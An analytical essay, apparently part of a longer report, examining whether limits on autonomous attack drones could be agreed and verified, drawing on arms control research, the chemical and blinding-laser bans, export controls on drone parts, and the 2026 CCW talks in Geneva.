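The case for catching only significant cheating is stronger for large one-way attack drones. Russia launches thousands of them in a month, so a few dozen undeclared ones would hardly matter. Building thousands requires a steady supply of engines and large airframes, and probably big assembly plants such as Alabuga, which outside researchers have identified. Inspectors allowed to watch the gates of such plants might be able to verify a cap of a few thousand drones a year. For FPVs, which small workshops can assemble from ordinary parts, even a cap in the hundreds of thousands would be difficult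 to check.

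## Comparative evidence: when states keep to limits on weapons

Governments have kept to some weapons limits that no inspector enforced, and have dropped others soon after a war began. Poor verification is therefore a serious problem for any limit on autonomous drones, but such a limit might still work. Three studies compare past attempts at arms control to explain why some worked, and each stresses a different cause.

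### Military value and horror

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They worked from case histories and built on criteria listed by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. They counted an attempt as a success if it restrained states, even if only for a time or with some violations.

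In their explanation, governments must want the limit, which depends on how useful and how horrible they find the weapon. The limit must also be workable, which is more likely if it draws a clear line, armies can obey it in combat, rivals can see whether they do, and few countries need to agree.

Whether states keep to limits on a weapon depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but their owners value them too much to give them up. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, yet armies used crossbows widely by the end of the twelfth century. Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans tend to work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, while an agreement's legal status seems to make little difference.

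Horror is hard to measure separately from a ban's success, because an analyst who knows that the ban succeeded may decide that the weapon must have seemed especially cruel. Scharre and Lamberth accept that judgements about cruelty are not always logical. Armies may kill an enemy soldier, for example, but may not use a laser to blind one permanently. Their framework is probably better for comparing weapons than for predicting which bans will last.

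Cheap autonomous drones meet few of the six conditions:

1. Their military value is high, because both armies in Ukraine depend on drones and autonomy helps a drone survive jamming.
2. Many people find it horrible that a machine might choose whom to kill, but the wounds are the same as those from a piloted drone.
3. A ban on machines that choose human targets would draw a fairly clear line. Limits on the area and duration of an attack would not.
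4. Armies would find it hard to comply when jamming cuts the link between the drone and the person who is supposed to decide.
5. Rivals could seldom see whether a drone had an autonomous mode.
6. Many countries would have to agree, because so many can build the weapon.

Controls on parts would improve two of these answers. Customs officers can apply a list of parts more easily than a rule about software, and a restriction on magnets would need the agreement of very few countries besides China. But the restriction would affect piloted drones too, so armies would give up even more. Scharre and Lamberth favour export controls on hardware chokepoints but warn that buyers may respond by building their own industry, as Ukraine's motor makers did.

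### What monitoring gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the rarity of arms control agreements mainly to the problem of monitoring. A state must reveal enough to prove that it is not cheating, but what it reveals may also help an enemy attack it. A weapon's usefulness does not fully explain why rivals fail to limit it, because if two equal rivals each build 100,000 drones, the balance between them may be the same as if neither had built any, and both will have paid for the drones.

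They set this out in a mathematical model with two states. One could arm in secret, while the other watches and could respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the two sides save by keeping the deal. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished. k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts future gains. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

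Suppose that δ is close to 1, an attempt costs 2 units and has a 10% chance of success, success is worth 60, and the deal saves 20. The temptation is 6 − 2 = 4. If the other side has a 5% chance of detecting an unfinished attempt, the expected loss is only 2.9, so the state cheats. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 5.6, so the deal can hold. The break-even chance of detection is about 11%.

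Inspections increase the chance of detecting violations, but they can also make the inspecting state more confident that it would win a war. If inspections reveal too much, that state may break the agreement. Sometimes no level of access is enough to detect violations reliably without making the inspected state unsafe.

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered battleships and other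 large warships, which spies could monitor well enough.

These cases are mostly contests between a few governments, whereas many states and armed groups build drones. The model also assumes that everyone learns immediately when secret arming succeeds, but an army could install autonomous targeting software without anyone else knowing until it attacked.

But a rival could also copy the change quickly. If that cut the value of cheating in the example from 60 to 30, the temptation would fall to 1, while the expected loss would be 2 even if nobody could detect an unfinished attempt. The deal could then hold without monitoring. Fast conversion makes cheating easier but also less rewarding, at least when the rival notices the first attacks and has time to respond. The rival's ability to copy the change matters little if those attacks destroy its air force on the ground.

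According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty after social unrest or a change of leader can also make arms control possible. A deal that looks hopeless under today's governments may therefore become possible under others.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the monitoring problem worse. They listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and split some by period to get 29 cases. They scored each case on how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armies and the civilian economy used the technology.

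The first score determines how closely inspectors need to look, and the second determines how many unrelated secrets they might see. When military and civilian versions look alike and both are widespread, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which agreements fail. They place drones in this zone from 2006 onwards, along with cyber weapons and recent space technology. Governments considered limits on drones in that period but agreed on none.

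The scores can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still launched from well-known pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Armies could in theory make their drones equally distinctive, but they would have to give up the civilian parts that make them cheap.

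The table applies the same tests to two kinds of drone and to their parts.

| Test | Small FPV drone | Shahed-type drone | Motor or ordinary chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks different from civilian goods | No, until somebody arms it | Yes | No |
| Has its own development and production | Mostly no | Mostly yes | No |
| Has a distinctive pattern of deployment | Partly | Yes | No |
| Takes long to convert from civilian use | No | Yes | No conversion needed |
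| Has many military uses | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Has many civilian uses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closest case in the study | Drones since 2006 | Cruise missiles | None, but probably the dead zone |

The prospects for limiting the Shahed are better. States have agreed to limit cruise missiles and have checked compliance through their own intelligence or restricted inspections. This supports the idea of capping large one-way attack drones at their assembly plants. A ban only on autonomy would still be hard to check, because the same airframe could fly to fixed coordinates or search for a target.

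Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data. They write that most of the technologies they excluded would have scored badly on both tests, and that no international agreement limits them. The second claim seems too broad, because they count multilateral export controls as a form of arms control, and the missile regime's list includes many components. But these controls govern trade between suppliers and buyers, and no two rivals appear to have capped their own supplies of an ordinary part.

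Their warning about inspections applies to parts as well. Inspecting a civilian drone factory could reveal trade secrets to a competitor and show an enemy which plants to bomb or sabotage in a war. Sales records carry a similar risk, because a list of an army's motor suppliers would help both inspectors and an enemy choosing missile targets.

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of their 29 cases strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. They defined the categories, scored the cases and judged the fit themselves, although they published their scoring rules. They count the lack of any agreement to limit motor vehicles as strong support, but governments may never have wanted one. The theory explains well why drones are hard to control, but the count of 23 probably overstates how strongly the evidence supports it.

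### The chemical weapons ban as a counterexample

Chemical weapons provide the best example of states limiting dual-use technology. Civilian chemical plants are widespread, and their products can be hard to distinguish from supplies for a weapons programme. Governments still agreed to a ban with intrusive inspections, and most have kept to it, although there have been violations in Syria and elsewhere.

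Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the small role of chemical weapons within armies. Specialised units handled them, so inspectors could examine a chemical site without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. On this account, states may be able to limit a technology even if it is common in civilian life, as long as armies use it narrowly.

However, they give biological technology since 1953 the same scores as chemical technology, and put it in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections comparable to those for chemical weapons, and the two scores cannot explain this difference. One likely reason is that a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, which inspectors can compare with a factory's records, whereas dangerous microbes can multiply from a tiny sample.

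Low military value only partly explains the ban on chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which makes it harder to breathe, see and aim. Most armies gave up a useful weapon because they expected an enemy to retaliate in kind and thought the suffering outweighed the advantage.

Drones resemble chemicals in their many civilian uses, and inspectors can at least count them. The main difference is that armies use drones for scouting, bombing, resupply and relaying radio signals, and an inspector who examined an army's motors would learn about all of these uses. Autonomous attack had a narrower role in 2025, when few drones could find their own targets, so it was closer to chemical weapons in this respect. A ban would be easier to agree on before armies come to rely on autonomous attack, but that opportunity is shrinking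 as Russia and Ukraine put AI on more of their drones.

### What governments want now

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. Their expert group had just finished three years of work under instructions to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

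Most governments at first supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish in a year. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text weakened during the week. By the early hours of Saturday, supporters had stopped insisting that the result be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and reportedly to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

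The parties will decide on the text's legal force after the experts have drafted it. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC had wanted governments to start negotiating a binding instrument in 2027.

Support for binding rules seems to be growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and at the conference it counted 98. The coalition's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a little stronger than Jurist's description of the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiations. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they would make up about three-quarters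 of its 128 members, but one objection can still stop them under the consensus rule.

Most of the main drone producers are missing from this group's leadership. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint working paper on the talks on behalf of 44 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan. The list does not include China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Turkey, Ukraine or the United States. A state may have many reasons for not sponsoring a paper, so its absence does not prove that it opposes a treaty.

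China has supported a narrow ban in principle. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, a cheap drone with a working off switch would be lawful, and the ban would have little effect on China's drone industry.

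Ukraine's actions suggest that it would not accept a strict limit during the war. It is buying guidance modules in large numbers and has tried to suspend its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty. Ukraine might more readily accept a rule that allowed autonomous attacks on tanks but not on people, though it would still have to trust Russia to obey the rule too.

The drafts would do little to control parts. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS includes neither a list of parts nor international inspections, and a later draft requires traceability for attacks but not for purchases. The CCW's members agreed in 2019 that states acquiring new weapons of this kind should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them, which is much weaker than a licensing rule. The new mandate leaves the instrument's content open, so a government could still propose controls on transfers,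 but Russia or the United States could block them.

### Restraint without inspectors

A norm can restrain armies even when nobody inspects them. In 1995, CCW members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban has no formal verification system but has worked well so far. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to its narrow scope. Armies give up little because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The ban is also less likely to go out of date than a technical threshold because it depends on what a laser is intended to do.

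A ban on autonomous attacks against people could work in a similar way if armies could still use autonomous drones against tanks and radars. Witnesses and recovered software might expose some violations, as investigators' findings in Zaporizhzhia suggest. But the comparison with blinding lasers is imperfect, because a soldier can easily do without such a laser, while many drone targets in Ukraine are individual soldiers.

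Fear of retaliation can replace inspections too, but only while each side believes the other is still holding back. Early in the Second World War, Hitler refrained from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond. German aircraft then hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated, and the restraint collapsed. Autonomous drones could cause many such accidents. If one hit an ambulance after misidentifying it as an army lorry, the other side would have little reason to believe it was an error.

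Submarine warfare is the clearest example of how wartime need can override a limit on weapons. Agreements between the world wars required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking the ship. The submarine usually had to surface to do this, which made it easy to attack, and navies soon abandoned the rule in the Second World War. A rule that drones must wait for a person's decision could fail in the same way once jamming put drones that obeyed it at a disadvantage.

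A violation does not always destroy a norm. War on the Rocks notes that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. Most countries continued to reject chemical weapons after Syria used them. But those countries had little need for chemical weapons, whereas the five that left the Mine Ban Treaty had begun to think they might need mines.

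Export controls avoid part of this problem because they require restraint from the supplier, not from the army that is fighting. The Australia Group has lasted since 1985 without a treaty, and its members give up some sales but not a weapon they need to survive. China could likewise restrict exports of drone motors without weakening its own army, since the war in Ukraine puts no military pressure on it to keep selling them. It would lose money, however, and has so far been more willing to restrict sales to Ukraine than to Russia.
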